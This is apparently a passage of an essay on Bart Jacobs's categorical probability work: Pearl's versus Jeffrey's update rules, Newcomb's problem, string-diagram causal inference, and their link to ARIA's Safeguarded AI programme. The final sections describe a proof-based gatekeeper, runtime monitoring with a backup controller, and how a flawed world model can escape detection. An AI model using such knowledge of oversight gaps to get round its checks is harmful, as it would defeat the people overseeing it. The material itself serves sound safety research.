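ω′(x) = sum over y of ρ(y) · ω(x) · c(x)(y) / τ(y)

1. The predicted probability of a positive result is τ = 0.01 · 0.9 + 0.99 · 0.05 = 0.0585, which leaves 0.9415 for a negative one.
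2. After a certain positive, the probability of disease is 0.009 / 0.0585, or about 15.4%.
3. After a certain negative, it is 0.001 / 0.9415, or about 0.1%.
4. The average is 0.8 · 15.4% + 0.2 · 0.1%, or about 12.3%.

The rules agree when the reader is completely sure of the result. Otherwise they differ, because positive results are rare. Pearl's rule treats the glimpse as 4-to-1 evidence for a positive result, but only 5.85% of results were expected to be positive, so the probability that this one was positive rises only to about 20%. Jeffrey's rule sets that probability to 80%. Pearl's rule would give 12.3% only if the glimpse were about 64-to-1 evidence for a positive result.

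So it matters whether the 80% already accounts for how rare positives are. If it comes from a scanner that misreads one result in five, it doesn't include that rarity, and Pearl's rule gives the right answer. But if a doctor who knows the figures reaches 80% after weighing them together with the glimpse, applying Pearl's rule would count the rarity twice.

### What each rule improves

Updating on evidence never lowers the expected match with that evidence. Jacobs (2021), in *Learning from What's Right and Learning from What's Wrong*, proves this by showing that the gain equals the variance of the match divided by its average, and a variance cannot be negative. Pearl's rule inherits the guarantee. The same paper proves that Jeffrey's rule never increases the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the observed probabilities ρ and the predicted ones τ:

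D(ρ, τ) = sum over y of ρ(y) · ln(ρ(y) / τ(y))

The divergence is zero when the prediction is exactly right and grows as it gets worse. Jacobs calls the first kind of improvement learning from what's right and the second learning from what's wrong, and shows that each rule can fail at the other's task. In the disease example neither fails:

| | Before | Pearl's rule | Jeffrey's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
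| Probability of disease | 1% | 3.1% | 12.3% |
| Expected match with the evidence | 0.235 | 0.246 | 0.293 |
| Divergence from 80% positive | 1.78 | 1.57 | 1.03 |

Jeffrey's rule does better here on both measures, including the one that Pearl's rule is guaranteed to improve. That doesn't make 12.3% the right answer for the faulty scanner, because the theorems guarantee only that a rule moves in a certain direction, and a larger move can go further than the evidence supports.

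The order of the evidence also matters under Jeffrey's rule, but not under Pearl's. Suppose the same person takes a second test, and the reader is only 30% sure that this one was positive. Pearl's rule gives a 1.6% probability of disease in either order, because it multiplies the prior by one factor for each test. Jeffrey's rule gives 22.5% if the 80% report comes first and 37.7% if it comes last. The last report has the most influence because each update uses current beliefs to work out what each test result would imply, then weights those results by the latest report's proportions.

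This dependence on order would be a defect in a hospital, where two doctors may read the same file in a different order, but Jacobs points out that it may suit a model of the human mind. His example is "Alice is pregnant; Bob visits Alice", which brings a different picture to mind when the two sentences are reversed. But listeners usually take the order of sentences as the order of events, so the two versions describe different events. The example is therefore weak evidence that the mind handles the same information differently in a different order. Jacobs also sees a link to predictive coding, a theory in which the brain constantly predicts what it will sense and corrects its errors, because Jeffrey's rule is guaranteed to reduce prediction error.

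### When to use which

Jacobs proposes using Jeffrey's rule to correct beliefs, when a surprising new state of affairs replaces what one had predicted, and Pearl's rule to improve them, when extra information can be added smoothly to what one already believes. An example from the economists and philosophers Dietrich, List and Bradley uses both. Ann thinks it equally likely that Bob, a job applicant, is competent or not. She opens his letter to learn about his work experience, but first notices that his written English is poor, which she had not thought to consider. She uses Jeffrey's rule to adjust her probability that he is competent to 1/8. Then she reads that he does have experience and treats this as ordinary evidence, which raises the probability to 4/11. Without the poor English, the experience would have raised it to 4/5.

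The weak point in Jacobs's guidance is the notion of surprise. He admits that the guidance remains vague, which makes it of little use when the stakes are high. In a textbook, David Barber asks how likely a burglary is if we are 70% sure we heard the alarm and the prior probability of a burglary is 1%. He uses Jeffrey's method and gets 69%, whereas Pearl's rule gives 2%. Knowing whether the noise was surprising does not help much in choosing between these answers. It is more useful to know whether the 70% describes only the sound or already takes into account how rarely the alarm goes off.

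Chan and Darwiche drew roughly the same distinction in 2005. In their account, which Jacobs quotes, Jeffrey's rule requires the evidence to be stated as the resulting belief, while Pearl's requires only the strength of the evidence. Jacobs objects that this description of Jeffrey's rule works only when each input leads to one certain output. In the disease example, the updated beliefs predict a positive result with a probability of about 15%, not 80%. However, the 15% is a prediction for a new test. The result that someone read in the dark does have an 80% probability after the update, so Chan and Darwiche's description holds as long as the model includes that result. It is also easier to ask a witness whether they are reporting their resulting belief or only the strength of the evidence than to ask whether something surprised them.

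### Several tests

In 2024 Jacobs sent about a hundred academic colleagues a puzzle in which the test results were certain. A disease has a prevalence of 5%, and a test is positive for 90% of the sick and 40% of the healthy. He asked how likely the disease is after two positive tests and one negative, and deliberately did not say whether all three tests were on the same person.

Seventeen people replied. Those in AI mostly treated the tests as evidence about a single patient and multiplied, as Pearl's rule does, which gives 4.3%. Those in medical statistics mostly calculated the probability of the three results as if each came from a different person, but none of them then used the matching update, Jeffrey's rule, which averages the conclusions from each test taken separately and gives 7.3%. Three respondents combined the statisticians' likelihood with Pearl's update. Jacobs shows that this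 mixture can make beliefs worse, because the observed results become less likely under the updated beliefs. In this case their probability falls from 0.312 to 0.308. He chose the numbers to produce this fall, and the sample is small, but the replies do show that specialists read a simple question in different ways.

Jacobs suggests informally that a rise in the probability of disease from 5% makes more sense than a fall, because two positives out of three is more than the expected 42.5%. This is mistaken for a single patient. A positive result is 2.25 times as likely for a sick person as for a healthy one, while a negative result is six times as likely for a healthy person as for a sick one. The two positives multiply the odds of disease by about five and the negative divides them by six, so the odds should fall slightly.

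Jeffrey's 7.3% is the share of three different people one should expect to be sick if the prevalence really is 5%. Jacobs therefore links Pearl's rule to clinical medicine and Jeffrey's to epidemiology. *Pearl's and Jeffrey's Update as Modes of Learning in Probabilistic Programming* (2023) draws the same contrast between an individual and a population, but does not claim to settle when to use each rule.

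The link to epidemiology is limited because Jeffrey's rule depends only on proportions. Two million positives out of three million tests also give 7.3%, although that much data would rule out a prevalence of 5%. Two thirds of tests would be positive only if about 53% of people were sick. Applying the rule repeatedly to the same data would move the estimate towards 53%, so a single application is better seen as one step of learning than as its result.

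Jacobs uses channels for much else in probability. Drawing balls from an urn, for example, is a channel from the urn's contents to possible handfuls. He describes these handfuls as multisets, which are sets in which an item can occur more than once. If an urn is 1/2 red, 1/3 green and 1/6 blue, and one puts each ball back after drawing it, three draws give one of each colour with probability 6 · 1/2 · 1/3 · 1/6 = 1/6. *Discrete Boltzmann distributions via multisets and their coefficients* (2025) applies multisets to physics. Jacobs has also used channels to describe conjugate priors, which are families of distributions that keep their form under updating. With such a prior, one can learn the bias of a coin by counting heads and tails. EfProb, a Python library that he developed with Kenta Cho, carries out such calculations, and one of the seventeen respondents used it.

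### Newcomb's problem

Di Lavore and colleagues hold that proper formalisation dispels confusion. Newcomb's problem is a hard test of this claim, because philosophers have disagreed about it for decades even though they understand the rules. One box contains $1, and a second contains either $10 or nothing. The player may take both boxes or only the second. Before the player chooses, a being that predicts choices puts $10 in the second box if it expects the player to take only that box, and otherwise leaves it empty.

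The program draws a prediction and a choice at random and conditions on their being equal. It then conditions on the choice and computes the payout. Taking one box yields $10 and taking both yields $1. If the prediction is right only 80% of the time, taking one box yields 0.8 · $10 = $8 on average and taking both yields 0.8 · $1 + 0.2 · $11 = $3. By this method, taking one box is better for any accuracy above 55%.

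Just before the line that observes the player's choice, the second box has a 50% probability of being full. In the 80% version, observing that the player takes one box raises this to 80%, and observing that the player takes both lowers it to 20%. The program therefore uses the player's own choice as evidence about what is in the box, as does evidential decision theory, which recommends the act that would be the best news to learn one had done.

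Causal decision theory recommends the act with the best effects, and the player's choice can't change what is already in the box. If the second box is full with probability p, taking only that box is worth 10p dollars and taking both is worth 10p + 1, so taking both is a dollar better for every value of p. With the program's starting value of 1/2, the two choices are worth $5 and $6.

Di Lavore and colleagues acknowledge that decision theories differ on the problem, but they also say it is generally accepted that a formalisation gives the wrong answer if it ignores the correlation between prediction and choice. A causal decision theorist can accept the correlation and agree that people who take one box usually leave richer, but still deny that this is a reason to take one box when the money is already in place. The program makes it easy to find the step on which the two sides disagree, as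 it did for the two games with doors. The players in those games only had to settle which one they were playing. Everyone already agrees on the game in this problem, and the programmer has to choose a theory of rational choice before writing the line that observes the choice.

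## String diagrams, causal reasoning and the link to Safeguarded AI

The dispute over Newcomb's problem comes from the difference between observing a choice and making it. The same difference matters when medical researchers ask whether smoking causes cancer, because data on people who chose to smoke do not directly show what would happen to people who were made to smoke. Jacobs studies this difference with string diagrams, in which boxes represent processes and wires represent the data passing between them. The diagrams have exact rules for rewriting one as another.

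### How to read a string diagram

In Jacobs's diagrams, data flow from bottom to top. A box with a wire below and a wire above is a channel, such as a medical test. A triangle with no wire below it is a distribution, since it produces a value without input. Connecting the output of one box to the input of another means doing one process after the other. Boxes drawn side by side run independently.

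A dot where a wire splits shows that its value is copied. Copying the result of a fair coin toss gives two results that always agree, whereas two separate tosses agree only half the time. A small bar at the end of a wire shows that its value is discarded, which in probability means summing over it. Discarding the test results from a joint distribution of disease and test results leaves only how common the disease is. Discarding everything a channel produces has the same effect as deleting the channel and discarding its input, because the channel's output probabilities add up to one for every input. Applying this rule removes parts of a diagram that don't affect the question. A theorem that goes back to André Joyal and Ross Street guarantees that sliding boxes and bending wires never changes the meaning of a diagram, so a series of drawings can serve as a proof.

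Cho and Jacobs (2017), in *Disintegration and Bayesian Inversion via String Diagrams*, use this language to define disintegration, which extracts a conditional probability, as a channel, from a joint distribution. Let ω give the probability of every pair (x, y), and let ω₁ be the distribution that remains after discarding y. A channel c is a disintegration of ω if drawing x from ω₁, copying it and sending one copy through c gives back exactly ω:

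ω(x, y) = ω₁(x) · c(x)(y)

With finitely many values, dividing ω(x, y) by ω₁(x) gives c. If some x has probability zero, the division is impossible and any distribution can be chosen for c(x). With continuous quantities, a disintegration may not exist, although it does for a large class of spaces that includes the real numbers.

Cho and Jacobs try this on a textbook table of 14 days that records the weather and whether anyone played outside. Disintegration turns the table into channels from "play" to each feature of the weather. For example, two of the nine days with play were sunny, four were overcast and three were rainy. Combining the channels and reversing them with Bayes' rule gives a 20.5% probability of play on a sunny, cool, humid and windy day.

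The textbook already had that answer. Cho and Jacobs added a definition that uses no numbers, so a proof by diagram holds in any category with suitable copying and discarding. They named these CD-categories, for "copy/discard". Others had already applied category theory to probability, and in 2012 Brendan Fong had drawn Bayesian networks, which are graphs of how variables depend on each other, as string diagrams. But Cho and Jacobs supplied axioms that others could build on. In 2020 Tobias Fritz developed the case in which every process is a channel, under the name Markov categories. The two kinds of category are now the usual setting for categorical probability.

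Jacobs had earlier introduced effectus theory, a common logic for classical, probabilistic and quantum systems. The EfProb library, used for the calculations in the 2017 paper, is named after the theory.

### Smoking, tar and cancer

Jacobs, Kissinger and Zanasi (2018), in *Causal Inference by String Diagram Surgery*, take up an example from Judea Pearl's book on causality, in which a scientist and a tobacco company argue over the same data. The data are invented, and for 100 people they look like this:

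| | Tar and cancer | Tar, no cancer | Cancer, no tar | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smokers | 20 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| Non-smokers | 2 | 1 | 10 | 50 |

Cancer affects 25 of the 37 smokers (67.6%) and 12 of the 63 non-smokers (19.0%). The scientist draws a diagram with a wire from smoking to cancer and concludes that smoking causes cancer. The company adds a hidden common cause, such as a genetic condition or a stressful job, with wires to both smoking and cancer. If this cause makes people both smoke and fall ill, smoking itself might be harmless. Both diagrams can produce the same figures for smoking and cancer, so we can't tell from those figures which diagram is right.

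A trial that decided at random who smokes could settle the question. Jacobs and his co-authors represent this intervention by cutting the diagram. They replace the box that determines whether a person smokes with a fifty-fifty distribution, discard the box's input from the hidden cause, and leave the rest of the diagram unchanged. No ethics committee would approve the trial, so they aim to calculate its result from the existing data.

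Tar in the lungs makes this possible, given two assumptions. Smoking must lead to cancer only through tar, and the hidden cause must affect tar only through smoking. Each assumption corresponds to a wire that is missing from the diagram. The calculation then has three steps:

1. Tar is present in 22 of the 37 smokers (59.5%) and 3 of the 63 non-smokers (4.8%). The hidden cause has no wire to tar, so these figures show the real effect of smoking on tar.
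2. To find the effect of tar on cancer, one compares people with the same smoking status and then averages over the whole population, 37% of whom smoke. With tar, the probability of cancer is 0.37 · 20/22 + 0.63 · 2/3 = 0.756. Without tar, it is 0.37 · 5/15 + 0.63 · 10/60 = 0.228.
3. People made to smoke would have tar 59.5% of the time, so their probability of cancer is 0.595 · 0.756 + 0.405 · 0.228, or 0.5423 before rounding the inputs. For people kept from smoking, the same sum with 4.8% gives 0.2535.

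| Probability of cancer | With smoking | Without smoking | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 0.676 | 0.190 | 3.5 |
| After the intervention | 0.5423 | 0.2535 | 2.1 |

About 60% of the observed gap remains after the intervention, and the hidden cause accounts for the rest. With other invented data, the correlation could be just as strong even if smoking had no effect on cancer or prevented it.

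The result depends heavily on the two missing wires. If people with stressful jobs also breathe second-hand smoke at work, the hidden cause affects tar other than through their own smoking, and step 2 no longer isolates the effect of tar. The data must also have full support, meaning that every combination occurs. If all smokers had tar and no non-smokers did, there would be no smokers without tar to compare with those who have it.

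Pearl's methods already solved this example. The diagrams add a separation between the causal structure and the probabilities. The cut changes only the diagram, so it works the same way whatever probabilities fill the boxes. To calculate the trial's result from the data, Jacobs and colleagues split the joint distribution into the channel from smoking to tar and a "comb", a diagram of everything else with a gap where that channel fits. Putting the channel back gives the original data, and putting it back with a cut in front gives the trial's result. The same step covers Pearl's two best-known criteria for interventions on a single variable. The paper proves that this pattern is sufficient for the calculation, but not that it is necessary.

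### A rule for removing boxes

In a diagram, a shaded box marks a part whose probabilities have to be rescaled, or normalised, after an observation. Such boxes are awkward because normalising two steps separately generally gives a different result from normalising them together. Earlier work had found rules for moving channels out of a box and for merging nested boxes, but these rules always left one box.

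*Compositional Inference for Bayesian Networks and Causality* (Jacobs, Széles and Stein, December 2025) added a rule for removing a shaded box. Suppose the box draws a value from a distribution and keeps it only if it equals the input. If the input is "smoker", only "smoker" remains, with probability 0.37, and rescaling turns the 0.37 into 1. The output always equals the input, so a plain wire can replace the box. The distribution must have full support, because an input with probability zero would leave nothing to rescale.

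With this rule, the smoking example works without combs, which had required a larger category whose boxes need not be probabilities. The rule gives the same results, 0.5423 and 0.2535. The paper also treats a fault tree, a diagram that engineers use to work out how failures of parts combine to make a system fail. The system fails with probability 1/8 if one chosen intermediate fault has occurred, and can't fail otherwise.

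A larger example is a well-known Bayesian network for diagnosing sick children. The method produces one channel that answers six queries about oxygen levels at once, and running the queries separately in a standard Python library gave the same answers. Jacobs and his co-authors suggest that hospitals could compute such channels in advance, though they call this speculation.

Boxes inside boxes arise when people reason about each other. Alice and Bob want to meet but have not agreed where, so each imagines what the other will do. If 60% of people favour the station and 40% the park, Bob goes to the station with probability 60% when he does not think about Alice. If he imagines Alice imagining him, the merging rule reduces the nested boxes to one containing the cubes of the original probabilities. His probability of going to the station then rises to 0.6³ / (0.6³ + 0.4³), or 77%. With more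 rounds of imagining, both end up at the station.

### Would the patient have survived?

An intervention concerns what would happen to people in general, while a counterfactual concerns a particular case in which something else actually happened. Jacobs and colleagues use an example from the computer scientist Elias Bareinboim and others, in which a patient received no treatment and died. The question is whether treatment would have saved the patient.

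The diagram contains the situation twice, once as it happened and once with the treatment imposed. The two copies share their background factors, such as the patient's natural resistance to the disease, because they describe the same patient. Conditioning on the first copy therefore gives information about those factors, which also applies to the second copy.

In the model, a quarter of patients are resistant, and treated patients survive if and only if they are resistant. Doctors mostly treat patients with symptoms, which only resistant patients show. Of 10,000 patients, one would expect 4,830 to die untreated, only 105 of them resistant. Treatment would have saved those 105, so the probability that it would have saved a patient who died untreated is 105/4,830, which is 1/46 or about 2%.

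Jacobs and his co-authors conclude that the treatment has little positive effect, but by their own figures, giving it to everyone would lower survival from 40% to 25%. A simple comparison would still make it look very effective, since 74% of treated patients in the model survive and only 32% of untreated ones. This difference arises because doctors give most of the treatment to people who are resistant anyway.

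The calculation assumes the complete mechanism is known, including how resistance works, which a hospital would rarely know. All the examples use variables with finitely many possible values. One of the properties behind the rules fails for continuous quantities such as blood pressure, so extending the method to them would require a different approach. A person currently does the rewriting by hand, and the paper leaves automation to future work.

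### What TA1.1 was meant to produce

Safeguarded AI is a £59 million programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British research funder. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's first director, Dalrymple (2024), argued that testing an AI system on a finite set of questions gives little assurance about untested situations. He proposed a "gatekeeper" that would let a system operate only within agreed limits, based on a proof that it meets a safety specification. Harm happens in a system's surroundings, so the proof needs a world model, a formal description of the environment against which the system's behaviour is checked.

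TA1.1, the theory strand, was to develop the languages for this. People, and later AI systems, would use them to write world models, specifications, neural-network controllers and proof certificates (arguments that a computer can check efficiently), according to *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA's 2024 introduction to its teams. The intended output was a single definition of the languages, about as long as a dissertation.

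String diagrams suggest how such a language could work. In a model of an electricity grid, one box might generate the weather and send copies to a box for demand and a box for solar power. The controller would be another box, with a neural network inside. Engineers could then replace the solar box with a better one without changing the rest.

The boxes can be channels if engineers know the probabilities. For cases where they don't, Dalrymple wanted the model to allow several possibilities without assigning them probabilities, and the proof to hold for the worst of them. Suppose a power line has a 1% to 3% chance of failing on a given day, and the controller then fails to prevent a blackout in 2% of cases. The proof has to use 3%, so the probability of such a blackout is at most 0.06% per day.

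Combining the two kinds of uncertainty is a particular problem for string diagrams. Boxes side by side have no order, but the order of an unknown choice and a coin toss can matter. Someone who has to call the coin before the toss is right half the time, but can always be right if allowed to call it afterwards. Dalrymple's 2024 list of questions for TA1.1 included how to combine the two so that the order makes no difference.

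One of his sample specifications limits the probability that an AI controller injures someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. This is the same kind of counterfactual as the one about the untreated patient. His list of modelling languages to unify included Bayesian networks and causal models, but also differential equations and systems that mix continuous motion with sudden jumps. The last two go well beyond the finite examples that Jacobs and his co-authors can handle.

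### Jacobs and the programme

The mathematics overlaps, but the public record shows no role for Jacobs in Safeguarded AI. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, a later overview of the tooling work, names the leaders of 22 TA1.1 projects, and he is not one of them. The 2024 introduction also names many team members, and Jacobs, Széles and Stein are not among them. Some projects list only a leader, so an unlisted role is possible.

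Jacobs's documented links to Safeguarded AI are through his co-authors. Fabio Zanasi, who worked with him on the smoking example, leads a TA1.1 project at University College London on complete sets of rules for string diagrams of probabilistic processes. Elena Di Lavore and Mario Román, who worked with him on the language for decision problems, are on Sam Staton's team at Oxford. The University of Oxford's *Employing Categorical Probability Towards Safe AI* dates the team's ARIA-funded project from October 2024 to September 2026.

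Di Lavore and colleagues acknowledge ARIA's support for Di Lavore and Román in their paper on decision problems, but mention no such support for Jacobs. The December 2025 paper names no funder. Dalrymple's thesis cites nothing by Jacobs, but it does cite work by Di Lavore and Román that the 2025 paper also builds on.

### The turn to verified software

The programme has since changed direction. ARIA cancelled an £18 million strand that was to develop the machine learning for the gatekeeper, and dropped plans for a second phase of applications in areas such as energy grids and supply chains. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's main page, AI had advanced faster than expected and cybersecurity had become the most urgent use for the programme's tools. In May 2026 ARIA published a new thesis centred on an open-source toolkit that large numbers of AI agents can use to produce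 formally verified software, control systems and models. Eight projects share £22 million to test whether AI can help prove things about software and hardware in real use, including code that runs on millions of Android devices. The theory strand continues, and ARIA now wants it to widen the range of systems that people can model, specify and certify. The new applications are closer to Jacobs's early proofs about Java programs than to his causal diagrams.

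The basic weakness of any such proof is that it does not rule out errors in the world model. If the model leaves out something important, the system can still do harm even though the proof is valid. Dalrymple answered that teams of humans must audit the models, which therefore have to be written in a form people can understand. While the system runs, software would also check whether incoming data still fit the model, and a more cautious backup controller would take over if the main one could no longer be shown to be safe.

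Monitoring can catch errors that show up in the data, but the smoking example contains one that does not. The scientist's first diagram, which has no hidden cause, fits the figures for smoking and cancer perfectly. It predicts that 19% of people would get cancer if nobody smoked, whereas the diagram with the hidden cause and tar predicts 25%. Monitoring would not reveal the error until somebody stopped people from smoking, so until then only the human auditors could find it. A diagram helps them by showing each assumption as a missing wire, but they still need to know enough medicine to recognise a wrong assumption.

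Software is an easier case, because the program can be modelled line by line. Even so, a proof that the Nedap voting machines counted correctly would not have covered the radio signals that revealed people's votes.
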